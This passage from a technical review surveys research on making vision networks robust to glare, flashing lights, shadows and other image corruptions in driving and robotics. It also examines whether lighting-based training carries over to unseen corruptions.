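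Some of the improvement may have come from something other than glare. The GLARE training and test images came from the same cameras and the same area, and for the rarest signs they came from the same videos. The training set also included copies of the GLARE images with added noise, blur and colour changes. A comparison with glare-free images from the same cameras would have isolated the effect of glare more clearly. Gray and colleagues chose images by lighting condition rather than by loss, so the study supports collecting glare images but does not show whether the hardest ones are especially useful.

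### Flashing emergency lights

Feldman and colleagues studied lens flare that changes from frame to frame. They put flashing red and blue lights on a parked car and filmed it with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. With the lights off, standard detectors identified the car with confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4, with SSD's at 0.03 in one frame.

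In a recording with a different camera and a blue light, the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. A light sensor measured the lamp flashing at the same rate, which is strong evidence that the flashing caused the changes. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not fill in the missed detections. The effect was strongest in the dark, where Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright daylight.

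The researchers' defence, Caracetamol, combines training with flare removal. They took 100,000 driving images, added random patches of red or blue light to the roughly 27,500 night scenes, and fine-tuned a copy of each detector on the resulting dataset. A separate network removes flare from each frame before the fine-tuned detector processes it. The original detector still runs on the unaltered frame, so the system keeps any object it would have found without the defence.

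Together, fine-tuning and flare removal raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound of confidence by 0.33, averaged across YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. These figures exclude SSD, which improved much less. The table shows results for the components separately, using YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles. Each cell gives average confidence, with the lower bound in brackets.

| Detector | Original | Fine-tuning only | Flare removal only | Both |
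|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 (0.18) | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.71 (0.59) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 (0.21) | 0.80 (0.48) | 0.63 (0.21) | 0.81 (0.45) |
| SSD | 0.49 (0.20) | 0.40 (0.16) | 0.46 (0.18) | 0.56 (0.23) |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of Faster R-CNN's improvement. YOLOv3 needed both fine-tuning and flare removal, and fine-tuning alone made SSD less confident. Flare removal alone helped none of the detectors. With each of four existing flare-removal methods, Faster R-CNN's average confidence fell from 0.63 to 0.59 or lower. Still, in examples from *FlareX* (2025), a detector found bicycles and motorcycles it had missed behind flare once a network had removed the flare.

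Even the effect of fine-tuning is uncertain, because the original detectors were trained on COCO and the fine-tuned ones were also trained on 100,000 driving images. Feldman and colleagues did not compare them with detectors fine-tuned on the same images without the added lights, so some of the gain may come from training on images of roads at night.

A detector could also become more confident in its false alarms, so higher confidence does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. The practical benefit depends on the confidence threshold at which a car acts. Fine-tuning alone raised the share of YOLOv3's detections with confidence above 0.5 from 51% to 89% but reduced the share above 0.7 from 33% to 1%.

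The study began with 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Feldman and colleagues caution that their results may not explain those crashes. They had no access to Tesla's detectors or to the crash footage, and investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The researchers also could not explain why the cars' radar had not detected the parked vehicles. The US road safety regulator told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing emergency lights, so flare is a plausible but unproven contributing cause.

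### Random shadows and edge maps

Shadows should be easier to train against, since they preserve most of the detail in an image, but the main studies used a very demanding test. Zhong and colleagues darkened a triangle on each traffic sign and searched for a position that made the network misread it. They defined robustness as the share of signs for which the search failed. Networks with standard training scored 1.7% on LISA and 9.5% on GTSRB, a dataset of German signs.

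Zhong and colleagues trained on random shadows because finding the worst shadow for every image would have required repeating the search throughout training. Robustness rose to 40.9% on LISA and 25.6% on GTSRB, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. On GTSRB, the average number of attempts in a successful search rose from 127 to 465.

These low figures show that random training left the network with many weak spots. They do not mean that it would misread most signs in natural shadow, because a tree or building rarely casts its shadow in the worst possible place. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether training on the worst shadows would have removed more of the weak spots.

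Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, described the earlier results as 25% and 40% robustness and tried to improve on them by changing the network's input. They added an edge map as a fourth channel alongside the usual red, green and blue. A shadow adds a few new lines to this map but usually leaves the outlines of the digits and symbols intact. They also tried a threshold map, which marks each pixel as lighter or darker than its surroundings.

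The table shows robustness on GTSRB at three shadow strengths. A remaining lightness of 43% is the average that Zhong and colleagues measured in real shadows.

| Training | 20% of lightness remains | 43% remains | 70% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.6% | 9.5% | 33.3% |
| Random shadows | 15.9% | 28.4% | 55.3% |
| Random shadows and threshold map | 73.8% | 76.6% | 78.6% |
| Random shadows and edge map | 75.4% | 78.0% | 85.5% |

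The edge map raised robustness to average shadows to 78%, with clean accuracy of about 98%. Mummadi and colleagues found that training on edge maps slightly lowered accuracy under corruption, but the two results are compatible because their edge maps replaced photographs in part of the training, while here the network always received the colours as well. Wang, Mayor and colleagues also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted signs, which may account for some of the gain. They consider the result too weak for critical tasks such as sign recognition, since the search still succeeded on more than a fifth of the signs.

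A model can also become more resistant to shadows without training on them. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested a method that trains on clean signs and written descriptions of them, and it gained up to 12.5 points under shadow.

### A robot arm that learned to ignore colour

Training with random lighting changes can make a network look robust while teaching it to ignore information it needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) reports this problem in robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

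The researchers began with simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard collection of tests for robot arms. They shone a spotlight on the workspace and searched for the colour, brightness, height and beam width that did the most harm. They then trained a second copy of SmolVLA, one of the models, with random changes to the images. These changes could shift colours to any hue, multiply brightness by anything from 0.2 to 3, remove colour saturation or increase it fourfold, and slightly alter contrast and sharpness. The researchers chose the ranges to avoid completely white or black images.

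The table shows how often the arm completed its task in three groups of LIBERO tasks. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers removed all colour from the images.

| Tasks and training | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, standard | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spatial, random changes | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
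| Object, standard | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Object, random changes | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10, standard | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-10, random changes | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

On the spatial tasks, the defence raised the success rate under the optimised spotlight from 0% to 78.8%. However, the defended model did equally well on grey images, which suggests that it had stopped using colour. The ordinary scores did not reveal this because the simulated tasks rarely require a robot to tell objects apart by colour alone.

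Watanabe and colleagues then tested a real robot arm on two tasks. In one, it had to put a red ball in a bin with no other ball present. In the other, it had to pick up a red or a blue ball, as instructed. They also trained a third version with the same random changes except to hue, a method they call ChromaGuard. They repeated the experiment with a second model, π0.5.

| Model and training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two colours, normal light | Two colours, spotlight |
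|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, standard | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA, all random changes | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA, hue fixed | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5, standard | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π0.5, all random changes | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| π0.5, hue fixed | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

With all the random changes, neither model succeeded in more than 48.8% of the trials that depended on colour, whereas SmolVLA without any defence succeeded in 78.8%. The paper's failure rates imply that in normal light the defended SmolVLA picked up the correct ball in 39 of 80 trials and the wrong one in 37, about what guessing would produce. The undefended version picked up the wrong ball only twice.

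Keeping hue fixed solved the problem for SmolVLA, which succeeded in 95.0% of colour trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. In normal light it never picked up the wrong ball. With π0.5, the same method achieved only 51.3% in normal light, and every failure involved the wrong colour. The undefended π0.5 had also confused the balls, which Watanabe and colleagues attribute to its original training. Fixing hue seems to protect a model's existing ability to recognise colour, but may not create that ability.

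Further tests with SmolVLA separated the effects of the individual changes. Fixing brightness as well as hue reduced success in the colour task under the spotlight from 88.8% to 60.0%. Fixing hue but narrowing the changes to brightness and saturation reduced it to 45.0%. None of these versions picked up the wrong ball in normal light, so fixing hue preserved the ability to tell colours apart. Wide variation in brightness provided much of the resistance to the spotlight. Fixing saturation as well as hue made almost no difference, with 87.5% success.

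The method has limits even with SmolVLA. When the choice was between red and pink, which have similar hues, success was 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight. All failures under the spotlight involved the wrong colour. The spotlight also stayed constant during each trial, so the study does not cover flashing lights.

Watanabe and colleagues describe their method as adversarial training and write its goal as a minimum over a maximum, but they drew the changes at random because searching for the worst change would have taken too much computation. The method is therefore random augmentation in the sense used here. The results show the value of choosing the right range of changes, but they provide no evidence that training on the hardest ones would work better.

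### What this means for signals and signs read by colour

Hue carries most of the information in a traffic light. In *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a simple rule based mainly on hue agreed with human labels for 97.81% of 11,318 traffic lights, with most of the errors on yellow. Shifting hue by a third of the colour circle turns a red light green. If the label is still "red", the network learns from that image that a green light can mean stop.

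Searching for hard examples could worsen the labelling errors that hue shifts cause. If a hue shift turns a red light green and the label stays "red", a network that reads colour correctly has a very high loss on that image, so worst-of-k selection would tend to choose it. The worst-case bound would then no longer hold, because the hue shift has changed the correct label.

One simple way to avoid the problem is to keep hue shifts very small. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) limits them to about 2.8% of the hue range in either direction, and the researchers also inspected altered images to check that the colour still looked the same. Another simple way is to change the label along with the colour. In *TigAug*, a study of traffic-light detectors, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) relabelled red lights as green when they turned them green.

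Lu and colleagues altered images in 12 ways, including lens flare, overexposure and underexposure. The changes lowered the average mAP of four detectors by 39.8%. Adding randomly chosen altered images to the training set raised mAP on altered test images by 67.5%, while mAP on the original images stayed about the same. These figures are averages over all 12 changes, some of which moved or rotated the lights rather than altering the illumination. Each test used a type of change that was also in training.

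None of these studies tested hue-preserving training on traffic signals, and the method cannot help when a lamp is so bright that it saturates all three colour channels and looks white. Testing on grey images is an easy way to check whether a detector has stopped using colour, but the result should be interpreted carefully because a detector can also tell red from green by the lamp's position. When Lu and colleagues changed a light's colour, they also flipped the light to keep red at the top or left. A detector trained on such images could rely on position alone, and then fail on a single flashing lamp that may be red or yellow.

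## Whether the gains carry over from lighting to other corruptions

The worst-case bound covers only the corruptions included in the search, so a network trained on difficult lighting has no guarantee against rain, sensor noise or motion blur. Only tests can show whether the training helps with these, and no published study appears to have run a decisive one. In the closest study, training on brightness changes alone barely helped with other corruptions, while training on a wider range of changes helped much more.

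### The experiment that would answer the question

The experiment needs one network design, one set of clean images, and a program that adds glare, shadow, darkness and overexposure. Researchers would train five versions of the network:

1. on clean images only;
2. on random lighting effects;
3. on the worst of several random lighting effects for each image;
4. on lighting effects found by gradient search;
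5. on adversarial pixel changes, with the radius tuned for accuracy under corruption.

Researchers would test every version of the model on lighting effects and on corruptions left out of training, namely noise, blur, weather and occlusion. They would need one version trained on varied lighting without the hard examples to tell whether a gain under blur came from the hard examples or just from the varied lighting.

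Every version should use the same amount of computation. If the lighting program and the network take equally long per pass, the version with random lighting should therefore train on more than four times as many batches as one that uses the worst of ten lighting conditions.

With A for accuracy, the share of the benefit that carries over is

$$\kappa=\frac{A_{\text{hard}}^{\text{unseen}}-A_{\text{random}}^{\text{unseen}}}{A_{\text{hard}}^{\text{lighting}}-A_{\text{random}}^{\text{lighting}}}$$

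Suppose that hard examples give 74% accuracy under lighting effects and 61% under unseen corruptions, and that random lighting gives 70% and 60%. Then κ is (61 − 60)/(74 − 70) = 0.25. If the network trained on clean images scored 55% under unseen corruptions, random lighting alone would provide five of the six points gained with hard examples. The ratio means little when its denominator is close to zero, which may well happen. In most of the direct comparisons on traffic signs, worst-of-ten selection did no better than random draws even on the corruption used in training, so there was no gain to carry over.

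The choice of severity and radius also needs care. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose splitting the corruptions into validation and test sets that look different from each other. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are unsuitable for validation because they resemble the test corruptions.

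Small differences would take many runs to detect, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues did five. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, researchers need about 17 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point.

Each existing study lacks part of this design. Robey and colleagues and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues mainly tested the corruptions their generators had learned. The AugMax, AdA and adversarial noise training papers tested unseen corruptions but did not search over lighting alone.

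### A steering network trained on its worst corruption levels

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (2021), Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained networks to output a steering angle from one image taken by a car's front camera. They used nine simple corruptions: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They reasoned that more complicated corruptions are roughly combinations of simple ones. Snow, for example, blurs and whitens an image.

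The method runs as follows:

1. Make altered copies of the whole dataset, each with one kind of change at one strength. Blur, noise and distortion have five strengths each, and the six colour shifts have five in each direction, which gives 75 copies.
2. Measure the current network's accuracy on validation images with each of these changes.
3. For each of the nine kinds of change, pick the strength with the lowest accuracy.
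4. Train for a fixed number of epochs on the nine chosen copies together with the clean images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. At the end, train briefly on clean images alone, and stop if overall accuracy starts to fall.

The strengths in step 1 are unevenly spaced. Shen and colleagues measured how far each change moved the images from the originals, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from two sets of images. They then placed more strengths where accuracy fell quickly as this distance grew.

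Worst-of-k selection picks a corruption for each image, whereas this method picks one strength for the whole dataset. This method also keeps all nine kinds of change in every round, so the search can't narrow training to a single kind. None of the steps requires a gradient through the corruption.

Shen and colleagues tested the networks on seven corruptions from ImageNet-C that were not used in training: snow, frost, fog, motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. They scored steering by mean accuracy, the share of predictions within a given tolerance of the correct angle, averaged over six tolerances from 1.5 to 75 degrees. Predictions that would steer a car off the road can therefore still count towards the score.

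The reported improvement of "up to 77%" on unseen corruptions is the largest gain for any single corruption and strength, in percentage points of mean accuracy, on driving recordings from Audi. The average gain on the same recordings was 32.7 points. For a gain of 77 points to be possible, the untreated network must have scored below 23%. AugMix's largest gain on the Audi recordings was 73 points, and its average was 27.4. Across five sets of driving data, the new method's average gain exceeded AugMix's by 0.7 to 5.3 points.

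Results on SullyChen, another driving dataset, show where the improvement came from. The table gives mean accuracy, averaged over five strengths.

| Unseen corruption | Untreated network | Trained on worst levels |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 52.5% | 82.6% |
| Snow | 55.8% | 81.4% |
| Motion blur | 66.0% | 83.9% |
| Fog | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Zoom blur | 81.9% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 86.3% | 90.0% |
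| Pixelation | 88.2% | 90.3% |

The gains on frost, snow and motion blur are large, but these "unseen" corruptions are not entirely new to the network. Training included Gaussian blur, which resembles motion blur, and lightening, which moves pixel values towards white much as thin fog does. It also included noise and lens distortion, so the experiment tests training on a mix of corruptions, not on lighting changes alone.

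Shen and colleagues also calculated a "generalization ratio", which divides mean accuracy on unseen corruptions by mean accuracy on the kinds used in training. The ratio was 0.94, but this overstates how well the gains carry over, because the unseen corruptions included pixelation and compression, which had hardly affected steering in the first place.

### How much came from the search, and how much from brightness

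The same study compared several training methods on SullyChen. In the table, the untreated network has an mCE of 100.

| Training | Average gain on unseen corruptions | mCE on unseen corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| All altered copies at once | 7.9 points | 81.5 |
| Adversarial changes to internal statistics | 8.2 points | 89.9 |
| MaxUp | 5.5 points | 81.8 |
| AugMix | 8.9 points | 87.8 |
| Worst levels | 9.1 points | 76.2 |
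| Worst levels, with frequency input | 13.8 points | 61.6 |

Training on the worst levels beat training on all the levels by 1.2 points. The larger gain of 13.8 points in the last row also involved a change to the network, which received the strength of each spatial frequency as an extra input channel. Shen and colleagues do not report results for the other methods with this channel, so the gain cannot be attributed to hard examples alone. The adversarial method in the table alters statistics inside the network instead of pixels, so its result does not show how PGD training would perform.

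Shen and colleagues also ran their method on SullyChen with fewer kinds of image change, including a version that used only brightness. This comparison comes closest to settling whether the gains carry over from lighting to other corruptions.

| Kinds of change in training | Clean accuracy | Average gain on unseen corruptions | mCE on unseen corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −3.3 points | 1.6 points | 98.5 |
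| Brightness, blue and blur | −0.8 points | 2.8 points | 95.6 |
| All nine | +2.1 points | 13.8 points | 61.6 |

Searching for the worst brightness levels gave about an eighth of the gain that all nine kinds of change gave, and it lowered clean accuracy. This is the most direct evidence available against carry-over from lighting, but it is limited to one dataset and one small network. Uniform brightness does not represent glare or shadow well, and the comparison did not include a version with random brightness levels.

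The method helped less with detection. With YOLOv4 on Audi images, it raised mean average precision under unseen corruptions by 2.9 points on average, compared with 2.0 for AugMix. Performance on clean images fell by about a point.

### Similarity between training and test corruptions

An earlier study, *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018), found almost no carry-over, even between corruptions of the same family. Networks trained directly on images with one distortion beat people on that distortion but did very poorly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not protect a network from uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount.

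In later experiments by Rusak and colleagues and by Nuhu and colleagues, however, training on Gaussian noise also helped with some other corruptions. Gains can therefore carry over, and the practical problem is to predict when they will.

Mintun and colleagues found that similarity is a good predictor, provided that the measure compares what the changes do to a network's features and not their names. They took a network with ordinary training and read the values in its last hidden layer, written here as h(x) for an image x. A change t, such as a blur, then has the average effect

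$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big]$$

To compare a training method with a test corruption, they drew 100,000 sample changes a from the method. They also averaged the effects of 100 random versions of the corruption c. The minimal sample distance is the gap between that average and the closest sample:

$$d=\min_{a}\;\big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

Suppose features have only two dimensions. Fog shifts them by (4, 0), and three training changes shift them by (0, 3), (1, 2) and (3.5, 0.5). The distances to fog are 5.0, 3.6 and 0.7, so d is 0.7. The average of the three training changes is much further from fog, at 3.1.

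The minimum is the better choice because a network needs only a few examples similar to the test corruption. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. This also helps explain why random draws do so well compared with searches. If a random method occasionally produces something close to the test corruption, producing it more often adds little.

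They then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple image changes, five geometric and four affecting colour. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance went with a lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was one of the exceptions, possibly because a single overall property varies too much from picture to picture for the measure to capture. The distance also failed to predict how well AutoAugment did on fog. The measure may therefore be least reliable for lighting and similar effects.

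In a smaller experiment relevant to lighting, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on one kind of change at a time and tested them on motion blur. Geometric changes helped a great deal, because overlaid copies of a shifted image look like blur, but colour changes did not help at all. The colour changes were random and did not simulate glare or shadow, but the result suggests that altering pixel values does little to prepare a network for lost detail.

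### Corruptions chosen to be unlike the benchmark

To test more widely whether the gains carry over, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten whose effects on features were least like those of the ImageNet-C corruptions. They matched the two sets in difficulty, so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. The table shows how much each training method lowered those errors.

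| Training | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on unlike corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 65% |
| AugMix | 8.9 points | 5.3 points | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 points | 6.7 points | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 points | 9.4 points | 55% |
| Adversarial noise | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 41% |
| Repainted photographs | 5.7 points | 1.9 points | 33% |
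| Patches of Gaussian noise | 8.8 points | 1.1 points | 13% |

Every method lost part of its benefit, and the narrowest lost the most. Adversarial noise training, the only method in the table that searches for hard examples, kept more of its gain than random patches of noise did, but less than the broad random methods. It cut the error on a new noise corruption from 68.6% to 35.8%, but raised the error on a checkerboard pattern, which hides parts of the image, from 49.4% to 56.9%. The comparison is imperfect because other groups trained the adversarial noise and DeepAugment networks, using different settings.

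Training on hard lighting would be narrow in the same way as training on noise. If it worked like training on adversarial noise, it would help with corruptions that resemble lighting effects, such as fog and lower contrast, but could worsen performance on others. Mintun and colleagues warn of the opposite case, a driving system that passes the usual benchmarks but fails in glare.

### Corruptions that follow the shape of a scene

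Most artificial corruptions treat an image as a flat sheet. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, by Kar, Yeo and colleagues, uses the distance to each point in the scene instead. Light at a pixel fades with distance d according to

$$I = R\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d}\big)$$

where R is the clear image, A is the light scattered by the fog and β is its thickness. With β at 0.05 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 61% of its contrast and one 60 metres away keeps 5%. The set of 20 corruptions also includes camera flash, cast shadows, several light sources at once, and low light with sensor noise.

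Kar and colleagues trained networks to predict which way each surface in an image faces. They compared a network trained on Taskonomy, a large set of scanned scenes, with one trained on Omnidata, a more varied mixture of datasets. They then trained the second network further on ordinary 2D corruptions, and finally on 3D focus, camera motion and lighting effects. The table gives average error multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The last column is for images with focus effects made with professional video software.

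| Training | Flat corruptions | 3D corruptions | Realistic focus effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskonomy | 7.47 | 6.89 | 12.39 |
| Omnidata | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 |
| Omnidata and flat corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 |
| Omnidata, flat and 3D effects | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 |

Training on flat corruptions lowered error by 10% on flat corruptions but only 3% on 3D ones. Much of the benefit can be lost even between two versions of the same effect, such as flat and distance-based blur. Adding the 3D effects to training lowered both errors by 8 to 9%, which is some evidence that realistic changes carry over better. Lighting was only one of the three 3D effects, and Kar and colleagues did not train on it separately.

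They also measured how strongly the damage from one corruption correlated with the damage from another, and found an average correlation of 0.30 between 2D and 3D corruptions. If the correlation between glare and blur is similarly low, choosing images by their loss under glare would do little to find the ones that are hardest under blur.

### Real fog, rain, snow and darkness

The successor to the steering method applies the same idea to segmentation, and its tests include real bad weather. *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation* (Zheng, Clements and colleagues, 2024) uses 24 kinds of change, including noise, blur, shifts of each colour channel, rotations, shears and sideways moves. For each kind, the method finds five strengths at which the current network's accuracy changes quickly, and repeats this analysis four times during training. In the published version, *Adaptive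 Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that the analysis runs about ten times faster than the earlier one and needs about 200 times less storage.

The 2024 version no longer trains on the worst level. If M_i is the network's segmentation score at strength i, the probability of drawing that strength is

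$$p_i=\frac{M_i^2}{\sum_j M_j^2}$$

With scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the mildest strength gets 38% of the draws and the most severe gets 3%. The paper's overview diagram shows more weight on harder levels, but the text agrees with the formula. Zheng and colleagues say they wanted mostly easier changes because robust segmentation tends to go with good performance on clean images. This line of work began with the worst levels and thus moved towards a weighted form of random augmentation.

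They trained on clear street scenes from Cityscapes and tested on ACDC's real street photographs in four conditions. The scores below are mean intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well the predicted area for each class overlaps the true one. The paper appears to swap the labels for mean IoU and average class accuracy, since mean IoU can never be higher than average class accuracy. The table uses the corrected labels.

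| Training | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.9 | 21.2 | 14.4 | 4.1 |
| AugMix | 32.7 | 27.8 | 21.3 | 10.9 |
| AutoAugment | 35.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 15.5 |
| Standard recipe from a software library | 47.1 | 32.6 | 29.9 | 8.5 |
| Sensitivity-guided | 48.6 | 34.5 | 29.9 | 9.2 |

The guided method scored best in fog and rain, but it led the library's standard recipe by less than 2 points. At night it did worse than AutoAugment and AugMix, although its training included darkened images. Zheng and colleagues suggest that darkening needed to be drawn more often than its fixed rate of one in 25. Another likely reason is that darkening an image does not reproduce the noise, headlights and lost detail of a real night.

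They also trained versions without some of the ingredients.

| Changes in training | Clean Cityscapes | ImageNet-C corruptions | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.7 | 24.9 | 14.6 |
| Photometric only | 42.4 | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| Geometric only | 70.2 | 31.4 | 27.2 |
| All kinds, uniform draws | 69.7 | 31.4 | 27.1 |
| All kinds, sensitivity-guided | 71.8 | 32.6 | 26.3 |

Photometric changes alter pixel values without moving anything, so the second row is the closest to training on lighting. The network in that row did slightly worse than the baseline on artificial corruptions and about 10 points better in real weather. Neither result is easy to interpret. The network's clean score was far below those of the last three networks, so it was a weak segmenter in any conditions. The baseline also scored higher on images altered with the training changes (44.5) than on clean ones, which is odd.

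The last two rows are more relevant to training on hard examples. Uniform sampling scored 0.8 points higher than guided sampling on ACDC, and geometric changes alone did about as well as uniform sampling from all kinds of changes. Guidance added 1.2 points on artificial corruptions, but the IoU scores for real weather show no such benefit.

Other results on ACDC confirm that a method's performance in one of the four conditions does not reliably predict its performance in the others. One of Mahin and colleagues' detectors handled fog but not night, and Yang and colleagues' methods for preserving early layers helped at night but not in rain.

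### Good under lighting changes, poor under blur

*COD10K-C*, a benchmark from June 2026, suggests that networks that cope with lighting changes do not necessarily cope with noise and blur. Sayem (2026) used 2,026 photographs to test four networks that find camouflaged animals, applying eight corruptions at five severities. The scores are Dice coefficients, which run from 0 (no overlap between the predicted and true outlines) to 1 (a perfect match). The first three networks are published models that Sayem did not retrain, and the fourth is his own.

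| Test images | SINet-v2 | ZoomNet | PFNet | RobustCODLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.734 | 0.699 | 0.681 | 0.685 |
| Darkened | 0.731 | 0.660 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| Lower contrast | 0.729 | 0.661 | 0.646 | 0.663 |
| Fog | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.675 |
| Rain | 0.632 | 0.567 | 0.539 | 0.664 |
| JPEG compression | 0.636 | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.626 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.566 | 0.531 | 0.477 | 0.566 |
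| Gaussian blur | 0.580 | 0.508 | 0.484 | 0.583 |
| Motion blur | 0.549 | 0.523 | 0.530 | 0.614 |

All four networks kept at least 94% of their clean score under darkening, lower contrast and fog, but the three published ones lost between 21% and 30% under noise and blur. This gap is larger than it would be in other tasks because a camouflaged animal differs from its background mainly in fine texture and edges, and blur removes both. The severities are also not matched across corruptions. The thickest fog mixed in 44% white, which is mild compared with the fog in ImageNet-C.

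The benchmark measures which weaknesses occur together but does not test training on lighting. Its results weaken the idea that a network must learn some general skill to withstand lighting changes, because SINet-v2 was almost unaffected by darkening but lost a quarter of its score under motion blur. Uniform darkening in software was nearly harmless in this benchmark, whereas real night was the hardest condition in the ACDC results.

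RobustCODLite trained on random versions of all eight corruptions, so its scores do not measure how well its gains carry over to unseen types. When Sayem left those corruptions out of training, the model's average score under corruption fell from 0.632 to 0.591. The model's extra frequency input and consistency loss contributed less.

### Disturbances that a video system has not met

The gains appear to carry over almost completely in one driving system. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, March 2026) adds a module to networks that combine images from six car cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. The researchers trained the module on random examples of five disturbances: fog, excess brightness, lost frames, and two pixel attacks, one of them PGD. They tested it on five others: snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and a third attack. The scores are the overlap between predicted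 and true vehicle areas, in per cent.

| Network | Clean | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | New, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.0 | 29.0 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 15.5 | 32.8 | 16.0 | 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 16.1 | 31.6 | 14.0 | 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 24.6 | 39.5 |

The improvement was as large on new disturbances as on familiar ones, probably because the module first predicts the current map from the previous map and the car's own movement. This prediction does not depend on whether the current image has snow or fog in it. The module then adds any useful detail from the damaged images. With LSS, the prediction step alone scored 26.7 on familiar disturbances, compared with 29.0 for the whole module.

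The individual scores fit this explanation. With the module, LSS scored between 28.27 and 28.39 on all seven natural disturbances, although they damage images in very different ways. But prediction can't fully explain the scores. In sequences of 50 consecutive damaged frames, the score on familiar disturbances fell by at most 2%, which would be hard to achieve without some information from the damaged images.

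Zhuo and colleagues drew the disturbances at random and don't report results for a network trained on the same disturbances without the module. RESBev is therefore good evidence for using earlier frames, but it doesn't show whether training on hard examples of fog or brightness helps with darkness or noise. SimpleBEV's restored score was also far below its clean score, so even a network made robust in this way loses a lot of detail.

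### Broad pretraining as an alternative

Training on varied data at a large scale can also make a network robust to a wide range of corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested several networks that owed their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, including a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a very large collection of loosely labelled images. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C, 20.0 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's, and 39.2% on the ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, 18.5 points lower. It kept over 90% of its advantage there, while the best augmentation method kept 65% of a much smaller advantage.

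The ResNeXt is a far larger network, so some of its advantage would exist without the extra data. The surface-direction experiment is a fairer comparison because it used the same network design throughout. Moving from Taskonomy to the more varied Omnidata lowered the error by 14% on flat corruptions and 11% on 3D ones. Training on flat corruptions afterwards lowered it by another 10% and 3%. The improvement from more varied data was more even, although Kar and colleagues also changed some training settings between the two datasets.

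MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé's traffic-sign study from August 2026 suggests that a small network can gain some of this breadth from a larger one. They used distillation, in which a "student" network learns from a larger "teacher", here a model pretrained on images and text. The student trained only on clean signs, yet it became more accurate under altered light, shadows and stickers. Stickers hide part of a sign and have little in common with shadows, so similarity between the student's training images and the test images cannot explain the gains on both. The benefit probably came from what the teacher had already learned.

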